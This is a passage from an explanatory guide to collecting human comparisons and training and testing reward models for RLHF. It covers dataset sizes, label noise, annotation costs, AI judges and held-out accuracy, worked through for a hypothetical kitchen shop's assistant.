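The biggest difference between these studies and real annotation is the judge. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used a fixed model that applied the same standard to every comparison. Even the noisy labels varied around fixed scores. Human annotators differ from one another, get tired and receive new guidelines, and the shop may change its mind about refunds. The counts in both studies therefore apply to a team whose standard doesn't change.

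### More comparisons or a larger reward model

Stiennon and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on the amount of training data and the size of the model. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

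At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points. A reward model about 3.6 times as large would add as much without any new annotation, though it would take more compute to run at every training step. An equal gain for each doubling means that accuracy grows in proportion to log M, so the human data at least resemble the simulations. But held-out accuracy is not the same as the quality of the trained policy, and it can't rise forever. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single annotator.

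A larger reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies against reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger reward model led to better results in mathematics and coding, but the smaller one led to better results on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general conversation. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in people's preferences. If so, the shop has more reason to increase the size of its reward model for questions with a clear answer than for tone.

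They also found that larger policies gain less from RLHF. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The shop's assistant, with 8 billion parameters, is close in size to the policy that improved more.

### More prompts or more answers to each prompt

The shop could collect 55,000 examples by having the assistant write five answers to each of 11,000 questions, or 40 answers to each of 1,375. Hou and colleagues studied this choice with mathematics problems, varying the number of problems and the number of solutions to each. They trained reward models on each dataset and used them to select the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. For the same total amount of data, more problems gave better results than more solutions per problem, and the difference was larger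 when the reward model chose from 64 solutions.

The labels in this experiment recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two answers people preferred, so the result may not carry over fully to customer support. The result fits what Ouyang and colleagues found for InstructGPT. Their annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the resulting pairs were so similar that a reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them together. They had to keep the pairs from each prompt together during training.

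The shop should therefore look for new questions before it pays for more answers to old ones. How the answers relate to one another can also matter. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the answers to each prompt share openings before they diverge, which in theory makes the reward model less uncertain for the same number of comparisons. Other savings of this kind are covered in "Collecting comparisons, their cost, and ways to need fewer".

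New questions don't have to cover new subjects. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers from internet forums, using 800,000 pairs from each forum and treating the answer with more votes as the better one. On RMB, a test of general preferences, the model trained on the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 76.7%, compared with 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 75.0%. With the same number of pairs, scores differed by up to 17 points between forums, but fell by less than two when the data was restricted to one subject.

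The comparisons used to train the reward model are separate from the prompts that the policy answers in the last step of training, and adding more prompts can also help less than hoped. Hou and colleagues gathered over 200,000 prompts, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then flattened while the reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the amount of newly collected training data was raised from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

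### When millions of comparisons add little

*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with public comparisons from more than 40 sources. Adding 12 million of these without checking them did not improve the reward model. When people and language models checked the data first, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

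A smaller experiment compared ways of checking. The initial reward model had an average test score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators checked extra data by reading only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for each comparison, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Differences of up to 0.6 points could come from the data samples, so the gain of 0.4 may not come from the checking, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain this way. In a separate test, checking by language models alone added 0.1 points.

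More data also helps with some qualities more than others. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange. Models of all sizes got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a known correct answer, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, no model showed a lasting benefit from more data.

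The researchers suspect that forum voters' preferences, particularly in style, differ from those of the people or models whose judgments the subjective tests use. When they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but extra training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open. For the shop, a large public dataset may be a good way to teach a reward model to detect a wrong deadline, but it is less likely to teach the model how warmly the shop wants to apologise.

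If the shop stops collecting comparisons too early, its reward model may make an already wordy assistant even wordier. Early in training, the *WorldPM* reward models picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Longer answers win more often on StackExchange, so length is an easy clue to learn first. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was right then rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

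A reward model that has already learned from other people's preferences needs fewer new comparisons. Wang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without training on forum votes, and trained it further on one of three public datasets. They then used it to choose the best of 64 answers to each question in Arena Hard, a test that uses an AI judge:

| Further training data | Score without forum votes | Score with forum votes |
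|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| About 100,000 comparisons | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| About 800,000 comparisons | 72.4 | 74.6 |

The model with forum training and 7,000 further comparisons beat the model with 100,000 comparisons and no forum training. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. When Wang and colleagues used real people's choices between chatbots to test the models that had no forum training, those trained on 7,000 and 100,000 comparisons were almost equally accurate, at 63.3% and 63.2%. The shop could likewise start from a public reward model, and its own comparisons would then only need to teach what is particular to the shop.

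### Dataset sizes from 2017 to 2026

Published dataset sizes roughly show how many comparisons developers have considered enough, though few tested whether a smaller dataset would have worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the earliest figures, for simulated robots and Atari games. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest collections of annotators' choices, which Meta commissioned for its chat models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public dataset of human preferences covering many tasks and languages.

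| Year | Work | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | About 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | – |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 per task, each a choice among four | – |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | – |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | – |
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | – | 100,000 |
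| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | About 1.4 million | – |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | About 15 million pairs, from forum votes | – |
| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | More than 40,000 | – |
| 2025 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Some of the first 1 million pairs | Most of 26 million pairs |
| 2026 | Aouad and colleagues | – | 300,000 |

The entries aren't all counts of the same thing. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the InstructGPT rankings amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but they cover only 33,000 prompts. Forum votes are human judgments, but the voters followed no guidelines and may not have read both answers.

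The number of comparisons annotators make has not risen steadily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is smaller than the summarisation dataset from 2020, even though it covers far more tasks. The datasets with more than 10 million pairs rely on votes or on labels from models.

### What sample-size theory adds

Theorists have worked out how many comparisons are enough to learn a reward function to a given precision. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe a method that asks for a human comparison only when the reward functions still under consideration disagree. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that it needs at most on the order of

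d² / (s² · g²)

comparisons. Here d measures how complicated the reward function is, and g is the error in the score that the training algorithm can tolerate. The last quantity, s, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen.

Halving the tolerable error quadruples the number of comparisons needed. So does doubling d, which in the simplest case is the number of features that affect quality. The slope of the choice probability matters because one-sided comparisons reveal little about the size of a difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is 0.25 when two answers have equal scores and about 0.045 when the scores differ by 3. If annotators almost always choose the kettle answer with the return link, the team learns that it is better, but not how much better.

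These formulas are worst-case guarantees with unknown constants, so the shop can't use them to calculate how many comparisons it needs. They also describe the precision of the scores, which is different from the policy quality described by the √log M rule. More data can improve precision fairly quickly, but policy quality improves slowly because exceptionally good answers are rare.

Having many comparisons does not guarantee a good policy if they cover the wrong kinds of answers. As Aouad and colleagues explain, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in 2023 that a policy can fail even when the estimated reward function converges on the right one. A more cautious estimate, which gives lower scores to answers on which there is little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers a good policy would give.

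### What noisy labels cost

Suppose an annotator would choose answer A with probability p, but a slip reverses the recorded choice with probability e. The probability that the record shows A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random slips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead just as clearly takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. The formula from Wang, Liu and Jin gives the same factor, because random slips also multiply the slope s by 1 − 2e.

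| Labels reversed at random | Multiplier | Comparisons needed to match 10,000 without slips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 12,300 |
| 16% | 2.2 | 21,600 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 25 | 250,000 |

As annotators mislabel a larger share of comparisons, the number of comparisons a reward model needs rises slowly at first and then steeply. Cutting the mislabeling rate from 30% to 16% is worth almost as much as tripling the dataset, and writing clearer guidelines may well be cheaper than paying for more annotation.

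The shop can estimate its own multiplier from the repeat test in its pilot (see "Defining "better" and testing whether annotators can apply it"). The multiplier is 1/(2r − 1), where r is repeat consistency. The pilot's repeat consistency of 80% gives a multiplier of 1.67, or between about 1.4 and 2.0 given the margin of error. At 68%, the rate in the study of personal ChatGPT questions, the multiplier would be 2.8.

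On the √log M curve, moderate noise does limited damage. With 16% of labels reversed, 20,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 9,250 with no labels reversed, which lowers the predicted gain by 0.13b. With 30% reversed, they are equivalent to 3,200, and the predicted gain falls by 0.31b, which is most of the benefit of increasing from 2,000 comparisons to 20,000.

All of this assumes that slips are independent, are equally likely in every comparison, and favour neither answer. Real annotators probably waver most when two answers are nearly equal. Reversing those labels does less harm, so the formula will tend to overstate the extra data needed. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly in close contests. At that rate, the formula would give a requirement of about nine times as much data. The repeat test can also lead to an overestimate, since it counts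 ordinary wavering over close calls as slips.

The formula doesn't cover errors that lean one way, such as Maria's preference for reassuring answers, because collecting more comparisons doesn't average them out.

### A starting figure for the shop

The shop might plan for the equivalent of 5,000 comparisons without slips. This is well above the 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn, and close to the 7,000 that proved useful when added to forum votes. The target is a judgment rather than a finding from the studies, and it makes most sense if the team starts from an existing reward model and keeps to one line of business. With a multiplier of 1.67, the team needs about 8,300 real comparisons, preferably spread over almost as many different questions.

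The team can then check whether it needs more comparisons by training separate reward models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of those it has, and testing them all on the same held-out questions. If accuracy is still rising clearly with each doubling, another 8,000 comparisons may be worth buying. If it has levelled off, the money is probably better spent on clearer guidelines, new kinds of questions or a larger reward model.

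The trend over several doublings of the data is more reliable than the result of any single one. Stiennon and colleagues gained only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy from a doubling, while the margin of error for an accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 held-out comparisons is almost 3 points.

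## Collecting comparisons, their cost, and ways to need fewer

The kitchen shop needs about 8,300 comparisons for its first reward model, and perhaps as many again if accuracy is still rising. It also needs a test set and repeats, and will probably discard some early work, so 20,000 comparisons is a sensible budget. At five minutes each, they would take about 1,667 hours and cost $66,700 at an assumed $40 an hour. An AI judge could label the same number for a few hundred dollars, and a public reward model would be free to download, but both would reflect somebody else's idea of a good answer.

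### Buying from a vendor

A team can hire its own annotators or pay a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes what buying from a vendor involves. Newcomers can struggle to find one, because vendors are short of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. The team and the vendor then agree on instructions, usually a long document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Vendors plan their annotators' time weeks ahead, so a team can't always postpone the work until its next model is ready.

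The vendor delivers the comparisons in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. A smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. In the first weeks, the team looks for instructions that annotators have misunderstood and asks the vendor to correct the mistakes. It usually discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

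This schedule is another reason to have the training system ready first, because the team has to train on one batch to know what to change in the next. Without a working system, the team can't tell the vendor much, but the contract continues and annotators keep comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. He also warns that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

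### What 20,000 comparisons cost

The shop can't afford a $500,000 contract, so it hires the ten annotators from its pilot directly. To finish in six weeks, each would have to work about 28 hours a week. The $66,700 pays for one label on each comparison, and quality checks add to it:

| Work | Judgments | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each comparison | 20,000 | 1,667 | $66,700 |
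| A second annotator on 10% | 2,000 | 167 | $6,700 |
| The same annotator again on 5% | 1,000 | 83 | $3,300 |
| A check by the shop's own staff on 5% | 1,000 | 83 | $3,300 |
| Total | 24,000 | 2,000 | $80,000 |

Five minutes is a cautious estimate. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 20,000 would take them seven to ten weeks. Some of them had written the paper and worked without pay, so their costs are a poor guide to market prices. Lambert puts a human comparison at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, a range that includes the shop's $3.33. If the shop's annotators average two minutes, the cost in the first row of the table drops to $26,700, but ten seconds is too short to check a deadline against the returns policy.

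The shop doesn't have to commit the whole sum at once. The first 8,300 comparisons cost about $27,700 before checks.

### Plain choices, grades and ties

Annotators can simply pick an answer, or they can also say how much better it is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia, asked whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better. They gave these grades a value m of 1, 2 or 3 and multiplied the usual loss by it:

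−m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

An older method, from Llama 2, instead subtracts m from the score difference inside the formula. Suppose an annotator calls one kettle answer "much better" and the reward model's scores differ by 1.2. The gradient with respect to that difference has a size of 0.23 under the ordinary loss, 0.69 under the multiplied loss, and 0.86 under the subtracted version. When the scores differ by 3, the gradient falls to 0.14 under the multiplied loss but is still 0.5 under the subtracted version, which trains the model toward a large gap for every "much better" label.

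On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the multiplied loss scored 92.7 and the other two each scored 91.5, so the grades helped only in the multiplied loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that values such as 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary. Its method learns from the data how large a score difference has to be before annotators move from "slightly better" to "better". The resulting models predicted the annotators' grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

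Learned cut-offs are useful because people use the same words differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while those from another vendor, Translated, hedged more often. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or one may have had easier prompts. If the shop changed vendor halfway through, the meaning of "much better" could change even if the new annotators picked the same winners.

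Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not let annotators call a tie, so that they would look harder for small differences. They then discarded 22% of the remaining pairs because the judgments averaged roughly zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset that allowed ties, and about 26% of its labels were ties. Whether or not it allows ties, a team can expect to pay for many comparisons that have no winner.

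Those comparisons are still worth keeping. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) varied the share of ties in the training data and found that including some produced a better reward model than including none. Training only on ties failed, since a reward model can fit them all by giving every answer the same score. A team can count a tie as half a vote for each answer, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. If the shop's annotators mark "no clear difference" between an answer with one friendly sentence and an answer with three, the reward model learns not to raise the score for the extra sentences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found a benefit from modelling ties, but had no human comparisons that recorded them.

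### One label each, or several

The shop can spread its labels over many pairs or have several people judge each pair. In the pilot, an estimated one choice in nine went against the annotator's usual view. If three annotators share the same view and independently choose against it at that rate, their majority goes against it only about 3.5% of the time.

Labeling each pair three times triples the price per pair. By the formula for noisy labels in the previous section, 10,000 labels on 10,000 different pairs are worth about 6,000 comparisons without slips, while the same number of labels on 3,333 pairs is worth about 2,900. Single labels are a better use of the money at every slip rate below 50%, as long as the shop has enough different questions to ask about. Repeated labels make sense for the test set, because errors there distort every later measurement, and for any type of question where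 the shop needs to know how much people disagree.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the expensive option of three to five annotators for each pair. They kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. These steps raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, and removing near-ties raised it to 0.88. Most of that rise was inevitable because they were deleting disagreements, so it is little evidence that the remaining labels were correct.

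### Who should judge

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Such experts are expensive and take a long time to book. At the shop, the experts are the customer service staff who know the returns policy. They should judge answers about refunds and warranties, while general annotators can judge tone and length.

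Experts still apply whatever guidelines they receive. The software engineers' guidelines covered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons scored 54.8%, barely better than guessing, on coding problems where only correctness counted. It had learned a reasonable standard that differed from the test's.

Customers are the cheapest judges of all. An app can show them two answers and record which they prefer, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. A thumb is not a comparison, although Lambert notes that some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, can use it directly. The larger problem is that customers haven't read the guidelines. They know whether an answer was quick and polite, but may not find out for weeks that it gave the wrong deadline. (For signals from a live product, see "Keeping a deployed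 model in continuous training".)

### Comparing the answers that teach the most

Much of an annotator's time goes on pairs that teach the reward model almost nothing. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, tested how far a system could cut the number of comparisons by choosing them well. They started from a supervised Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 varied training prompts, and built up their method in four versions:

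1. Offline: the starting model writes all the pairs. The team collects every choice, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy.
2. Periodic: after every 400 batches of 64 choices, the team retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next pairs.
3. Online: both models change a little after every batch of 64. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random.
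4. Information-directed: this works like the online version, but the system picks the pair of answers whose comparison it expects to be most informative.

To make that last choice, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network starts with different random weights but learns from the same comparisons, so their predictions differ mainly where data is scarce. For every possible pair among the 16 answers, each network predicts the probability that the judge will choose the first answer. The system submits the pair on which these predictions vary most.

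A pair can be a close call without the networks disagreeing about it. If all 100 networks give a pair of kettle answers a 50% chance each way, another label would add little. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, a label will show which half is wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

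Online training tends to collapse. With earlier methods, the model improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. A team can go back to an earlier checkpoint or learn more slowly, but both gave worse final results in experiments by Asghari and colleagues, who changed the training signal instead. Their policy learns from p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that an answer beats the other one, so an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. They add a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to both. A nudge of 0.05 changes the signals to +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better answer by more than it lowers the worse one. With the nudge, the collapse did not occur.

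The information-directed version used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version's performance with 200,000. The periodic and online versions also beat the offline one, so part of the reduction comes from comparing the current policy's answers.

A reward model, rather than people, made all of these choices. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also scored the final policies. Like the judges in the gold reward model experiments, it applied a single standard. Its choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula the learning system assumed.

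The report's 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and projected that a million well-chosen comparisons would match a billion offline ones. They had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. On the same curves, the saving shrinks as the number of comparisons falls, so the shop shouldn't assume it could manage with a tenth of its 8,300 comparisons.

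The method also needs a fast training system. Ten annotators working at five minutes per comparison finish a batch of 64 in 32 minutes. In that time, the system would have to update both models and write 1,024 new answers, or the annotators would sit idle. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes a lighter version that retrains only a small network on top of fixed text representations, which takes a few minutes for 10,000 labels. The paper recommends small batches with frequent retraining, and it tested batches of 125 to 1,000.

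### Do uncertain pairs make the best data?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. It had 30 open models answer each prompt and used a language model as the judge. The best methods chose pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. They beat a method that chose purely by uncertainty and, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, did as well as fixed ways of choosing pairs.

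The results may conflict less than they seem to. Melikidze and colleagues wanted datasets that would also work for DPO, where a wide gap gives the policy a clear example to follow. Asghari and colleagues used the labels only to improve a reward model. The shop plans to train a reward model, so choosing comparisons by uncertainty fits that plan better. However, neither study tested its method with human annotators.

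Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some published methods can also collect comparisons that don't resolve the uncertainty they were meant to resolve. Suppose an assistant tries two new styles of answering because there is too little data on how either compares with its usual style. If both answers in every pair come from its new policy, annotators will mostly compare the new styles with each other. Those comparisons show which new style is better but not whether either improves on the usual one, and in the worst case this problem persists for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan propose taking one answer from the previous policy and one from the current policy.

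Simpler methods can help on a small budget. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, got their best results by pairing answers as in a Swiss chess tournament, with an extra rule that favours informative pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests having people pick the best of a larger set of answers when labels are scarce, and using smaller sets when an AI judge makes labels cheap. Finding the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons over three rounds. The paper says it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. The extra comparisons may not matter for images, which people can take in at a glance, but eight long answers about a returns policy are a lot to read.

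### Letting a model judge

Lambert puts the cost of AI feedback at less than a cent per comparison, so 20,000 labels cost under $200. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same money buys from people and from models. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. In a synthetic comparison, models write the conversation and both answers, then choose between the answers. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the chosen answers and then with DPO.

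Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more helped little or even did harm. Human data barely helped at $1,000, which buys only 769 comparisons. At $13,000, it overtook synthetic data on general helpfulness for two of the three models. It never matched synthetic data on summarisation, where one model won 59% of contests with the best human data and 72% with the best synthetic data.

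The comparison is a little unfair to the human annotators. Another AI judge picked the winners, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The models also learned to imitate the chosen answers, and the synthetic answers came from a much newer model than the summaries in the human dataset, which dates from 2020. So some of the synthetic data's advantage probably came from better writing rather than better judging.

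Labels from an AI judge reflect that model's preferences, which can differ from people's. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their reward model with an earlier one from Skywork, whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. On three groups of test questions with human labels, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other. On three groups with GPT-4 labels, the Skywork model was ahead by 11 to 19 points. A team that trained and tested with GPT-4 would have seen a large improvement that people would hardly notice. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of GPT-4's labels.

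The shop can push the judge towards its own standard by giving it the ranked guidelines and the current returns policy. It can also add a few human labels, but the method of combining them matters. Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of data within a $13,000 budget, and on average the mixtures almost never beat the better single source. *RLTHF* (2025) sent selected comparisons to people and left the rest to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, with people labelling only 6% of the comparisons, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on a summarisation dataset with people labelling 7%. The 89.6% is surprisingly high for a dataset whose makers reported only 63% agreement on helpfulness, so the test labels may have been cleaner than the original ones.

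Human labels can also serve as examples for an AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* showed its AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled, which raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over AI judging without examples. After eight rounds of filtering data, the full process with human guidance scored 79.0, compared with 74.2 for a version without human guidance.

### Borrowing a reward model or a dataset

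A public reward model removes the need for new labels if its standard is close enough, but the wrong one can leave the assistant worse than it was before reinforcement learning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested several by using them to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the shop's assistant. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 33.2 on four tests of general conversation. Training against the best new reward model raised this to 40.9, but training against an older Skywork model lowered it to 31.6.

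The new model's standard comes from Skywork's small group of annotators, AI judges that followed their examples, and labels from more than 40 public sources. The model agreed with people on 81.2% of a private set of comparisons, but Skywork chose that set too. None of those people knew the kettle shop's deadlines or how many apologies the shop considers enough.

Public datasets let a team train its own reward model and leave out material that doesn't fit, but training on as many as possible is a poor strategy. Skywork trained one reward model on almost all the popular public datasets together, and it averaged 68.9 on seven tests. Models trained on a single dataset scored between 44.8 and 69.4.

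Datasets built from votes reflect the taste of a forum's users. Banerjee and colleagues used one that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three of their models ended up worse than before training. People upvote comments for being funny or visible early as well as for being helpful, and the comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not fix the problem.

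If the shop uses *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it also adopts Nvidia's guidelines and the habits of the dataset's two vendors. Nvidia trained a reward model on the English part, from Scale AI, and used it to train a model with 70 billion parameters, whose score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0. But this reward model favored longer answers, and the shop's assistant is already wordy. Given a short correct answer and a short wrong one, the reward model chose correctly 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, from Translated, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The shop should run this check on any reward model it borrows.

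### A small dataset with careful labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is the best-known argument for a small dataset. It contains 7,118 pairs, fewer than the shop plans to collect in its first round. A reward model trained on it scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. Nvidia used this reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Training the same Llama model on the comparisons with DPO left its score at about 53, so the separate reward model made a large difference in this case.

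The dataset cost more than its size suggests, because Nvidia started with roughly 10,100 pairs and paid for three to five judgments on most of them, or about 30,000 to 50,000 in all. At the shop's rate of $3.33 per judgment, that would cost between $100,000 and $170,000. The reward model's score also depended on its starting model, which had 70 billion parameters, and on earlier training on separate helpfulness ratings of individual answers. Without those ratings, the best version scored 92.7.

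Its labels reflect Nvidia's guidelines as Scale AI's annotators understood them. The shop would do better to copy the method than to reuse the labels, and to apply it where the shop's own policy differs from general good manners.

The shop could reasonably start from a public reward model that passes the length check, have an AI judge apply the written guidelines to 20,000 comparisons, and send about 6.5% of them to its annotators, as *RLTHF* did. Those 1,300 human comparisons would take 108 hours and cost about $4,300 instead of $66,700. The saving depends on how often the AI judge agrees with the shop. To measure this, the annotators can first label 500 randomly chosen comparisons, for about $1,700, without seeing the judge's choices. If agreement is close to the 75% to 79% that GPT-4o started from in *RLTHF*, the plan is worth trying. If it is much lower, the team should fix the judge's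 instructions before paying for anything else.

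## Testing a reward model before training against it

The kitchen shop now has a reward model and must decide whether its scores are reliable enough to train against. The reward model must make the choices people would make, both on questions it hasn't seen and on answers the assistant writes, which may not resemble those in the training data. Its scores must also remain accurate once training pushes the policy toward high scores and the policy starts to produce answers that no annotator has compared. The tests below start with the one that requires the fewest resources, on stored comparisons, and move closer to the conditions of a training run.

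### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The team keeps 1,000 comparisons out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people picked. If this held-out accuracy is 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.8 points, so if another reward model scores 71% on a similar test, the difference is too small to show that it is better.

All comparisons for the same prompt should go in the same set, either training or test. If they are divided between the two, the reward model may rely on what it learned about that prompt instead of evaluating the new answers. The team should also keep all comparisons from one or two annotators out of the training set. If accuracy drops on those comparisons, the reward model has probably learned the habits of the annotators it was trained on.

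Overall accuracy can hide weak areas. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public reward model on pairs where people had a clear favourite. The model picked the human winner in 71% of 120 maths pairs but only 57% of 195 coding pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The shop should report accuracy separately for refunds, warranties and product advice. It can also report accuracy for each annotator, but with 100 test comparisons per person the margin of error is about 9 points, so only large differences are informative. In *TASTE* (2026), two groups of five professional designers ranked AI-generated graphics, and each group had one member who disagreed with the others on almost every criterion. The paper suggests giving such a person's labels less weight or collecting second opinions, rather than dropping the person.

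The source of the test answers matters as much as the split. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A gold reward model stood in for human judgment. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was right on 76% of UltraFeedback pairs and 59% of the policy's pairs. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63% and 66%. A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the first model, even though it was worse at judging the policy's answers, so the shop's test pairs should come from its own assistant.

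### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect reward model can't match every label, because annotators sometimes disagree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 73% as the agreement rate for InstructGPT's annotators. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer under the guidelines, and that each annotator finds it with probability q, independently of the others. As with repeat consistency, two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would score about 84% against single labels. If a reward model finds the right answer with probability m, its measured accuracy is 0.84m + 0.16(1 − m), so a model that scores 70% finds the right answer about 79% of the time.

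The 84% figure assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If instead 46% are so obvious that everyone agrees and the other 54% are coin tosses, annotators still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model also scores only 73%. The real ceiling is between 73% and 84%, and it is lower when more of the comparisons are close calls. In *TASTE*, about half of the pairs split the five designers three to two. A model that always chose the majority's pick would match an individual designer's choice about 74% of the time, and it would still match about 69% of the time if all five people had chosen at random.

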